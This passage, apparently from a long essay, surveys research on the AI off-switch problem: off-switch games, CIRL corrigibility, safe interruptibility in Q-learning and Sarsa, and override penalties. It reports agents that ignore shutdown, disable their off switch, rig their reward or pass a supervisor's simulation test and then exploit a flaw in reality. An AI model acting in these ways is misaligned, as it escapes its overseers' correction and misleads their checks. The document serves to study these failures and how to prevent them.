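Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach a stronger conclusion about costs in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In their model, a robot that is certain of a rational person's utility has no reason to avoid deferring to that person if messages are free, but never defers if messages cost anything. They interpret this as disabling the switch and advise people who value an off switch not to penalise messages to the robot. The advice is sound for penalties that a designer chooses. For real costs, the result shows only that the robot won't ask before acting. That disables the switch only if acting without asking also prevents the person from stopping the robot later.

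### Mistaken people and misheard answers

Deferring is less valuable if the person sometimes stops good actions and allows bad ones. Suppose she makes each mistake with probability x. Deferring is then worth 8(1 − x) − x = 8 − 9x, which is less than 7 if she errs more than one time in nine. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the robot should still defer if there is no penalty, but a penalty of about 2.4 is enough to change its preference, compared with 5 when she makes no mistakes. The threshold falls because deferring is less useful and the robot is also penalised when she stops a good action.

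*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalises the calculation to any belief about U and any pattern of human errors. If the robot expects its action to be good on average, acting is better than deferring when the benefit lost through the human's mistaken stops exceeds the harm averted by her correct ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β makes her choices more random. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

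Δ = σ²S − |μ|C.

S measures how quickly she becomes more likely to let the robot act as U rises, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. When μ is positive, overruling the robot means stopping it, so an override penalty of c changes the gain to σ²S − (μ + c)C. The penalty therefore reduces the gain by as much as if the robot had become c points more optimistic about its action while her behaviour stayed the same.

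Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a robot can also wrongly judge an adult unfit to override it, which is one reason to be cautious about letting it decide whose overrides count.

Even if the person decides correctly, the robot may misunderstand her. In Neth (2025), *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 points to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 points on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. If Rob misheard "yes" as "no", or the reverse, just 2 per cent of the time, asking would be worth about 39.7, and Rob would do better to book without asking.

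Neth also questions the assumption that a robot will value information. An agent that gives special weight to worst cases may refuse free information because it could be misleading. An agent that is unsure whether it will update its beliefs correctly may also refuse it.

A robot that knows something the person doesn't may have a reason not to wait even if neither of them makes mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

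| User's system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its requests. On version 1.0, running the code would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would be worth +2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. So the assistant has a reason to bypass her, even though she is rational and they share the same interests.

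The problem disappears if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, but Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make an assistant defer less than it would with no communication. In an adapted version of this game, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds deference into the agent's objective rather than relying on uncertainty.

### Repeated play

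*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a 100-round game of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. The robot proposes the first of its two possible actions, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the first action is worse than doing nothing, but the second might be good, and shutting down would give up the remaining 99 rounds. It therefore ignores the instruction, does nothing for one round, and proposes the second action.

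The essay fixes this by letting her answer "wait" as well as "shut down". She can then reject one action and keep the robot available for a better one, so telling it to shut down implies that none of the actions is worth proposing. An override penalty could weaken this fix if it also applied to "wait", because the robot would lose points for letting her choose between its proposals.

However, repetition can make the robot more willing to accept a penalty. Suppose it faces the same decision in each of 100 rounds, with U at +10 or −5 as before, and can learn which only by asking. If it never asks, it expects 700 points. If it asks once and applies the answer to every round, it expects 800 − 0.2c, so it prefers not to ask only if the penalty c exceeds 500. If each round brings a new, unrelated decision, the threshold stays at 5.

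In either case, the robot has a reason to ask only while it still has something to learn. This is harmless if the robot ends up with the right answer, but if it becomes confident in a wrong one, it stops deferring when the person most needs to correct it.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this danger in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), using a model called a *supervision POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the whole state. Here, the robot cannot observe θ, a list of weights for how much the person cares about different features of an outcome. For a thermostat, the features might be warmth and energy use. At each step, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to obey.

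A robot with an accurate model never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if the person makes mistakes. As the robot learns θ, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that serve the person best.

But an occupant might turn up the heating to dry a damp wall when the thermostat's model has no feature for damp. Her orders would then look like mistakes. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than by always obeying. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend models with more features and, for now, designs that err on the side of obedience.

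They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and records how often it would have followed an order if that order had been its only evidence about θ. If the robot's model is adequate, this rate should be close to 100%. If the rate is too low, the model is probably missing some features, and the robot continues to obey.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a different kind of error can defeat this test. Suppose the robot's software treats a better action and a worse one as the same action. The person always chooses the better one, and the robot predicts her choice perfectly because it can't tell the difference. After the trial period, it may perform the worse one every time. If the better action was to shut down, the robot will ignore shutdown instructions permanently.

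Carey's main counterexamples use a supervision POMDP in which the robot's reward function may contain a sign error. The hidden weight θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a risky path, whose true value to the person is 2 − 52θ, or a safe path worth 1. One robot in ten has the sign error and calculates the value of the risky path as 2 + 52θ. This robot prefers the risky path whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing the person tells it about θ can change its decision. In one game out of twenty, the robot has the error and θ is 1, so she loses 50 points. These games reduce her average score by 2.5 points, and she can't gain more than 2 in any game, so her average is negative however she plays.

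Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason. If programmers instead make the robot shut down automatically when told to, the human can order the safe path and shut down any robot that takes the risky one, which raises her average to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the switch does not work, it takes that route, because it expects people to occasionally press the switch by mistake.

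Carey then tries two repairs. The first is a large reward for shutting down, which makes working robots shut down as well, so the person gains nothing. The second is a simple form of *indifference*, a design in which the agent expects the same value whether or not a person overrides it. The faulty robot then stays on the route where the switch works if it would lose even a little value by avoiding the switch, but it avoids the switch if doing so would gain it a little value, for example because it can reuse the switch's parts. An override penalty would increase the gain from avoiding the switch by c times the probability that the robot assigns to being shut down.

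The original theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are accurate, so these examples do not refute it, but they do count against relying on it in practice. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described such games as primarily an analytical tool. He said that building current systems as solutions to them would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, because methods for tracking uncertainty about goals were not good enough. He still thought that researchers could use the games to identify what to work on, starting with better estimates of that uncertainty.

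*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* suggests that a robot's failure to shut down may not be catastrophic. When a person rejects a proposal, the robots in the paper's examples usually pause or ask for more information even if they do not shut down, so they are unlikely to carry out the rejected action. Carey's faulty robot, however, goes ahead with the action, and the person loses 50 points.

One reader argued in the comments on the essay that human mistakes matter less than a wrong model of them, since a robot that knew exactly how someone errs could allow for it. The reader also doubted the essay's suggestion that people should evaluate only small, simple actions, because a person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would have no idea what the bits might do. The person who replied agreed that wrong models of people were a severe problem, and suggested that robots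 use several models of human behaviour rather than rely on one.

Carey favours a shutdown mechanism that relies on fewer assumptions. A small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, would detect shutdown commands and override the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore this module, and a small incentive to keep it, even if its reward function or beliefs are wrong. An override penalty undermines both conditions, because it gives even a robot that correctly models the person's wishes a reason to remove the module.

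## Learning algorithms that ignore overrides and those that avoid them

Carey's shutdown module is safe only if the rest of the system has no reason to remove it. One way to build such a system is to train it with an algorithm whose value estimates are the same whether or not people override the system. Some common algorithms come close to this, but only if overrides carry no penalty.

### Safe interruptibility

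Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that had a reason to stay indoors once people started carrying it in from the rain. To keep such experiences from biasing what a robot learns, they propose that an override should change the robot's behaviour but not its surroundings or observations. In this kind of override, which they call an interruption, a person presses a button and the robot temporarily follows a different policy, for example by stepping back from a cliff.

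In their model, I(s) is the probability that an interruption is called for in state s, and π_INT is the policy the agent follows during one. A third quantity, θ, sets how reliably the agent complies. If π is the agent's own policy, it takes action a with probability

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s).

θ is a setting in the agent's software and has nothing to do with how often people press the button. At θ = 0.9, the agent obeys nine presses out of ten and ignores the tenth.

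An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any rule I for when to interrupt it and any policy π_INT it must follow while interrupted, there is a schedule on which θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, rises to 1 while the agent's own choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such an agent learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to provoke them. The definition does not cover an agent that blocks the interruption button for another reason, such as because doing so gives it a shorter route to its goal.

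### One interrupted step in Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning has this property and an equally well-known algorithm, Sarsa, does not. The two differ in one term. Written for rewards, the Q-learning update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) ],

and the Sarsa update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ].

In both Q-learning and Sarsa, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then adds to r the value of the best action available in s′, whatever the agent does next, while Sarsa adds the value of a′, the action the agent takes next. Sarsa is named after the sequence its update uses (state, action, reward, state, action).

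Orseau and Armstrong compare the two kinds of algorithm in a problem with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there. In the second state, action a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take action b, which earns nothing in that state. Without interruptions, always taking action a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and staying in the first state with action b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

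Suppose the agent has already learned the correct values for the problem without interruptions. In the first state, a is worth 2 and b is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. In the second, a is worth 2 and b is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent now takes a in the first state, earns 1 and moves to the second, where a person interrupts and forces b. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new estimates for a in the first state are

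Q-learning: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 2,

Sarsa: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.75.

Q-learning's estimate is unchanged. Sarsa's has fallen below its estimate of 1.9 for b, so the agent now prefers to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. With a lower learning rate, this change in preference would take several interruptions. Staying is also the right choice for an agent that expects interruptions to continue, because if θ is at least 0.5, going to the second state is worth at most 1.75, compared with 1.8 for staying.

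In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) summarises the idea roughly as updating after an interruption as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected. This describes the Q-learning calculation above, where the second state keeps its value of 2. The agent still learns from the forced step, but only that b earns nothing there, which is true.

Sarsa needs only a small change. Orseau and Armstrong's variant, Safe Sarsa, updates its value estimates using a next action a′ drawn from the agent's own policy, even when a person has forced a different one.

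The example also shows why θ has to start below 1. Suppose the agent obeyed every interruption from the beginning, a person interrupted every visit to the second state, and the agent's initial estimate for action a there was zero. The agent would never try a in that state, so the estimate would stay at zero. The second state would then seem to be worth at most 1.45, and Q-learning would avoid it just as Sarsa does. One schedule that prevents this is θ = 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, combined with exploration that declines at a similar rate. After 100 visits the agent still ignores one interruption in ten, and after 10,000 visits one in a hundred. This is acceptable for a thermostat but not for an industrial robot, which should probably obey its emergency stop every time, even if the guarantee is lost.

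Other conditions are easy to break in software. *Q*-learning must record the action that the agent carried out, not the one it proposed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that the code had to be changed for this reason when Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning, was tested on the paper's off-switch problem. With the change, Rainbow ignored the interruptions. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly and learns from the actions that policy produces, learned to press the button that disabled them. The update must also continue past the interruption. If the training software ends the episode there, the update loses its term for future value. This is why the simulated lander of Pronovost and colleagues learned to avoid interventions that carried no penalty.

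Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer this as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. No computer could run this agent, so the proof only shows that an agent can in principle be both highly capable and safely interruptible. Their results also cover only single agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that when several agents learn together, interruptions may change the joint policy they learn. For example, if an occupant keeps overriding the heating, a separate controller for the blinds learns to work with the temperatures she chose.

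### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt generalise this analysis with the *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds a function P(a | π, s) to the states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, reward function and discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process. This function gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. If a thermostat's virtual policy is to choose 17 degrees every evening, and the occupant changes this to 21 on 16 evenings in a hundred, its empirical policy is 17 degrees on 84 evenings and 21 on the other 16.

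Because P takes the whole policy as an input, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network, or tests it in simulation, before deciding whether to let it act. An agent can therefore escape modification in two ways. It can steer towards situations where people are less able to override it, which Langlois and Everitt call an *adversarial state incentive*. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor does not object, for instance by appearing easier to understand than it is, which they call an *adversarial policy incentive*.

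They analyse four algorithms:

- *Q-learning* converges to the values of the best policy for the process without modifications, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state. It has neither incentive.
- *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action in its update from the virtual policy, like Safe Sarsa. It converges to the same values as Q-learning if it also gradually stops exploring.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that is actually executed. If it converges, its values correctly include future modifications, but it chooses its current action as though nobody would modify that one. It has the state incentive only.
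- *Evolution strategies* try out many variants of a policy and keep changing it in the direction of those that earn the most. They aim for the highest reward given the modifications, so they have both incentives, although the search can get stuck on a policy that is only better than its neighbours.

Empirical Sarsa may never converge. In one counterexample, the supervisor replaces an action only if the agent is certain to choose it. The action looks best while the agent sometimes chooses something else, but becomes a bad choice once the agent always chooses it.

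Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether its update uses the next action from before or after the override. Earlier researchers had thought it depended on whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is following, like Sarsa, or can learn about a different one, like Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is of the first kind and still ignores overrides, so this cannot be the explanation.

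### A supervisor who checks a simulation

To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt gave each algorithm a choice between doing a task in a simulation and in reality. One time in ten, the agent ended up in the one it had not chosen. In both, it could complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, exploiting the flaw earned 1 and 3, and aborting lost 3 points in either. Whenever the agent entered the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced the agent to abort.

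Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs of ten million steps each. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task. The last two columns give results from two grid problems adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, the agent can disable its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which 90 per cent of its actions are random.

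| Algorithm | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

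Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa at first completed the real task as intended, which earns 1.8 on average. Their performance then fell because they learned to keep trying to exploit the flaw, although the supervisor stopped them every time. Empirical Sarsa also tried to exploit the flaw when it was in the real task, but it learned to expect poor results there and chose the simulation. The evolution strategy completed the task in the simulation, so the supervisor let it proceed, and it then exploited the flaw in the real task.

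Langlois and Everitt suggest that the two algorithms with the lowest reward are arguably the best to have, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward function has a flaw. When the supervisor tests the evolution strategy, they find nothing wrong.

The whisky problem shows the disadvantage of ignoring changes to the agent's actions. Q-learning drinks the whisky because it evaluates drinking as though it will walk straight to its goal afterwards. The same algorithms that avoid the whisky disable the off switch, because both behaviours result from taking later changes to their actions into account. A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by recording the agent's intended action for changes it should learn to avoid, and the executed action for changes it should ignore. Virtual Sarsa's results are less consistent than the table suggests. Individual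 runs on the off-switch problem fluctuated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to the fixed learning rate.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in proportion to the reward it earns, fit none of these descriptions. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the modification made the agent's favoured actions less likely to happen. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning, which ignored the modification, and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE to later work, and Orseau and Armstrong had also left open whether methods that search for a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. A2C is partly a policy-gradient method, so its use of the off-switch button is a reason for caution.

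Ignoring overrides can also leave an agent badly prepared for them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that someone interrupts for an hour at two o'clock every night. The robot should not resist, but it should put down anything fragile first. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to take that precaution.

Automated controllers can also have difficulty resuming control after an override. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone whose steering a supervisor temporarily took over. The reward covered progress, separation from other aircraft and collisions, with no penalty for overrides. The drone's policy relied on a memory of past observations, which the supervisor's manoeuvres disrupted, making collisions more likely after the drone regained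 control. The best of three redesigned networks, which received information about the interruption, had 74 per cent fewer of these collisions, so taking account of the override was safer for this drone than ignoring it.

### Adding the penalty

All of these guarantees assume that the reward depends on the state and the executed action, not on who chose the action. In the supervisor's test, the agent loses 3 points for aborting, whether the supervisor forces it to abort or it decides to by itself. An override penalty breaks this assumption, because the controller loses a point only when a person steps in.

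Empirical Sarsa and Q-learning value the thermostat's keypad lock differently. Suppose first that there is no penalty for overrides, but the warmer setting the occupant chooses uses an extra point's worth of energy, with the other numbers unchanged from the earlier example. Empirical Sarsa includes the energy she will use, so it values the lock at 1.28 points, the same as if each override were penalised by one point. Q-learning attributes the extra energy to the warmer setting, which its own policy would not choose. Its estimates therefore include no extra energy use on any future evening, locked or unlocked, so it values the lock at a loss of one point.

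Now remove the energy cost and subtract c points for each override instead. The Q-learning update becomes

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r − c·o + γ max Q(s′, ·) ],

where o is 1 if the occupant overrides the thermostat's setting a and 0 if she doesn't. If she overrides it with probability φ(s, a), the average of the term in brackets is

r(s, a) − c φ(s, a) + γ E[ max Q(s′, ·) ].

This is ordinary Q-learning for a problem in which each action's expected reward is reduced by c times its chance of provoking an override. Langlois and Everitt's convergence theorem allows random rewards, so it still applies if that chance depends only on the state and the setting the thermostat carried out. But it now guarantees that Q-learning will find the best policy for a problem in which overrides are penalised.

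The penalty affects the estimates in two places. The term c φ(s, a) lowers the value of settings that the occupant tends to override, as the designer intended. The maximum over the next state's actions is also lower in states where every setting risks an override, so Q-learning reduces the value of whatever led there. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state problem, suppose the step that leads to the interruption loses one point, as in the robot experiments of Luo and colleagues. Q-learning's new estimate for a in the first state is then

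0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (1 − 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1.5.

This is below the 1.9 for b, so Q-learning now stays in the first state, as Sarsa did without a penalty. In the long run, going to the second state is worth at most 2 − cθ. Once θ is close to 1, any penalty much above 0.2 keeps the agent away.

In the thermostat example, suppose c = 1 and the state includes whether the dial is locked. Locking the dial then gains 1.28 points under Q-learning too, and waiting a day would only delay that gain, so Q-learning converges to locking the dial at once. At c = 0, locking the dial is worth −1 and leaving it unlocked is worth 0, so Q-learning leaves it unlocked.

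Applying the penalty to the executed action, in the hope of keeping Q-learning indifferent to overrides, would teach the agent to undervalue the action the human chose. If the thermostat chooses 17 degrees and the occupant immediately changes this to 21, the update would subtract the point from the value of 21 degrees, the temperature she wants. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that replace an agent's unsafe actions, describes the combinations engineers use, which credit the executed action with its ordinary reward, apply the penalty to the action the agent proposed, or do both. Only a penalty applied to the agent's own choice can teach it to choose better, but such a penalty also rewards it for making overrides less likely.

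Engineers include the penalty so that the agent learns to avoid actions that would be overridden. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a program, the shield, that replaces unsafe actions before they happen. Without a penalty, the agent never has to learn to avoid those actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Similarly, if a thermostat didn't learn from its occupant's overrides, she would have to turn the dial every cold evening.

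Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse a related problem with a safeguard that moves each unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Many different unsafe actions lead to the same result and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell a small mistake from a serious one. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which often works better than a constant penalty or none. The penalty is reasonable when the safeguard is a fixed calculation that the agent cannot influence. But an agent can lock out, mislead or discourage the occupant of a house, and Q-learning does not prevent this once her overrides carry a penalty.

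### Moving the agent into a simulated world

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison try to hide the loss of reward from the agent. When a person presses the button, the agent starts receiving sensor data from a simulated copy of its surroundings, and its commands go to a simulated body. The person steers the real robot by remote control while the agent continues its task in the simulation and keeps earning reward, so it never learns that the button can reduce its reward.

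Returning the agent to the real world is harder, because the person may have moved the robot a long way from its work. If the agent had to walk back, it would lose reward on the way and could learn to associate that loss with the button. Riedl and Harrison therefore make a copy of the agent that cannot learn. The copy walks the real robot back while the original continues in the simulation. The original resumes control once the robot reaches a place that earns the highest reward the agent has received.

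They tested this on the small grid where the agent can disable the button that interrupts its work. Without interruptions, the agent earned 9,967 points in a 1,000-step trial. When a person interrupted it during ordinary training, it learned to disable the button and earned 9,945. With the simulated world, it did not disable the button and again earned 9,967, even though the real robot spent 263 steps away from its work.

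When the researchers handed the robot back immediately rather than step by step, the agent's reward fell to 9,758. The agent still left the button alone, but it disabled the button every time after they moved it by one square and removed the penalty for being outside the work area. With the full procedure, the agent did not disable the button even in this version.

These results depend heavily on the quality of the simulation. If the task is harder there than in reality, the agent can learn to avoid the button, and if it is easier, the agent can learn to seek interruptions. A small grid is easy to copy, but a simulated house would have to include an occupant who behaves as the real one would have if she had not touched the dial. The agent must also be unable to inspect or change the software that switches its sensors, and its policy must already be good enough to find the way back. Riedl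 and Harrison acknowledge these limits and do not prove that the method always works. The method is also likely to become less reliable as agents get better at telling a simulation from reality.

If an override penalty takes a point from the agent whenever somebody presses the button, the agent has an incentive to disable the button, however well the simulation hides everything else. The designer could have the simulation hide the penalty too, but the thermostat would then receive no signal that the occupant had been cold.

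## Changing the feedback signal

A designer may want the thermostat to learn from its occupant's overrides without gaining anything by preventing them. Several remedies change what the controller learns from each override, and the keypad lock is a useful test of each. With a penalty of one point per override, the lock gains the controller 1.28 points and better heating gains it 1.14. A remedy passes if the controller no longer gains points from the lock, though ideally it would still gain them from better heating.

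### Copying the occupant's corrections

*A reinforcement learning approach for thermostat setpoint preference learning* (Elehwany, Ouf and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that learns from the temperature an occupant chooses, which a penalty does not record. The algorithm imitates unsolicited overrides, which are changes people make without being asked what they want. It is off-policy, so it can learn from settings it did not choose. In EnergyPlus, a program that simulates buildings, it quickly learned every simulated occupant's preferences with very little experimentation. It also saved substantial energy with most of them, although the savings depended on their preferences and how erratically they used the thermostat.

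In its simplest form, imitation moves the controller's setting u for a given situation towards the temperature h that the occupant chose:

u ← u + α(h − u).

With α = 0.5, three overrides to 21 degrees move the setting from 17 to 19, then 20, then 20.5. Under this rule, there is no score to improve by reducing overrides, so the lock has no benefit for the controller and still wastes a point's worth of energy.

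The incentive returns if the designer turns the mismatch into a reward. Suppose the controller loses half a point for each degree between its setting and hers, and she usually corrects it by two degrees. It then loses one point for each override and nothing on an evening without one, so a controller that plans ahead again gains 1.28 points from the lock. Adding energy costs to the reward can have the same effect, because preventing her from choosing a warmer setting saves energy. Mozer rejected imitation for ACHE because it ignored the energy bill, so a designer who fixes that fault has to avoid bringing back the incentive.

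Experiments with robots suggest that an operator's corrections can be more useful as examples to imitate than as grounds for a penalty. Iavorskaia and colleagues use them in both ways. On an easy peg-insertion task, their full method reached 100 per cent success after eight minutes of training. Without the penalty, it reached 92 per cent and had not converged after 30 minutes. Without imitating the corrections, it reached 20 per cent. They made this comparison on one task, so the results may differ on others.

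### A reward the agent cannot influence

A controller that imitates overrides still affects which overrides it receives. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem in agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its example, a parent's advice determines whether a child becomes a banker or a doctor. Banking is worth 10 points to a child who should be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 point to a child who should be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal worth more points by asking the mother.

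Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change which reward function it should expect to learn. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. In symbols, the probability of a reward function R after a history h of actions and observations must have the form

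P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The designer fixes P(R | μ) in advance. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but not which reward function goes with each μ.

An agent can still gain by manipulating its reward function even when it cannot change the expected reward function. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays White or Black depending on a coin toss and receives a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for the two sides. White's victory and Black's victory remain equally likely to become its goal, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the program earns its point by losing, which is much easier than winning.

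For the thermostat, the result depends on how the designer defines the occupant's preference. Suppose the occupant is equally likely to prefer 17 or 21 degrees. Each evening, satisfying a preference for 17 is worth 1 point, satisfying a preference for 21 is worth 0.6 because of the energy used, and holding the wrong temperature is worth 0. These values ignore the energy the lock wastes.

If the designer defines her preference as whatever the dial shows at the end of the month, the thermostat's expected reward with a working dial is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 points an evening. Locking the dial at 17 makes 17 her preference by definition, which raises the expected reward to 1. If her preference is a fact about her and the dial only provides evidence of it, the locked thermostat has to guess. Its best guess is 17, which gives an expected reward of 0.5, so locking the dial lowers the expected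 reward by 0.3 points an evening.

An agent can also avoid feedback even when the feedback carries no penalty. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid with two possible reward functions. The banker function gave 10 points for collecting money, the doctor function gave 1 point for collecting a stethoscope, and both deducted 0.1 for each move. The agent could ask a parent which to be, and until it asked, it gave the two functions equal weight. When both parents would have answered "doctor", it learned not to ask. It went straight for the money, which it valued at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points, but which scored −0.1 under the doctor function its parents would have chosen.

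Their remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the experiment, the default was to go and ask the mother, so the correct career was the one she would have named. An agent that already knew her answer would be "doctor" went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. The equivalent for the thermostat is the temperature the occupant would have chosen on a non-learning thermostat. A designer could estimate this by installing one for a month and recording how the occupant uses it.

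Neither the lock nor the occupant can change last month's record, though the occupant may want a warmer house after an illness or the birth of a child. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly" be riggable, so the designer has to decide a great deal in advance. This is a serious drawback in a home, where people's needs change and the dial is meant to let them respond.

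### Selective silence

Even if the controller has no incentive to distort the record of overrides, the record can mislead it. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, which uses data from 27,764 smart thermostats, estimates that people take about 30 minutes on average to make a change of 2°F (1.1°C), but only about 15 minutes to make a change of 8°F (4.4°C). Someone who leaves the room after 20 minutes is therefore less likely to appear in the record if they were slightly cold than if they were very cold.

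Suppose the thermostat holds 19 degrees for 100 evenings. The occupant is content on 80 of them, wants 20 degrees on ten and wants 23 on the other ten. She overrides on six of the evenings when she wants 20 and all ten when she wants 23, for a total of 16 overrides, as in the original example. Across the 20 evenings when she wants more heat, she wants 21.5 degrees on average, but her overrides average 21.9. If somebody turns on the lock and she looks up the code on only four of the evenings when she wants 23, the average override rises to 23.

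Counting each silent evening as approval of 19 degrees creates the opposite error. The occupant wanted an average of 19.5 degrees over all 100 evenings. This method gives almost exactly that when the dial works, but 19.2 when the lock is on. RIFT worked even with a supervisor who missed 99 per cent of mistakes, but that supervisor missed all kinds equally often, whereas an occupant who puts up with mild discomfort lets small errors pass more often than large ones.

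An uninfluenceable learner can make this error too. Suppose it starts with even odds that the occupant is content, and assumes that if she is not, she overrides on 80 per cent of cold evenings, when the real figure is 20 per cent. After two evenings without an override, it will be 96 per cent sure that she is content, when it should be 61 per cent sure. The controller did not cause her silence and had no reason to, but it will still keep her cold.

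It is still common to treat the absence of an override as approval. For self-driving cars, *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) takes the absence of an intervention to mean that the car's actions match human expectations. *BrainBox AI's Comfort speaks in more than one way* describes a field study in an academic building in Ottawa. The controller made small changes to the temperature and used a multi-armed bandit, a method that compares options by trying them repeatedly, to find the best settings. A setting "won" if it used less energy without prompting an override and "lost" if somebody overrode it.

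The controller cut energy use in one zone by up to 12.7 per cent and kept another warmer because its occupants preferred that. Since it could only choose temperatures and people kept control of the thermostat, it could not lock them out. But the energy savings do not measure how many people were comfortable, and occupants who had given up on the thermostat would have counted as successes.

### Shorter horizons

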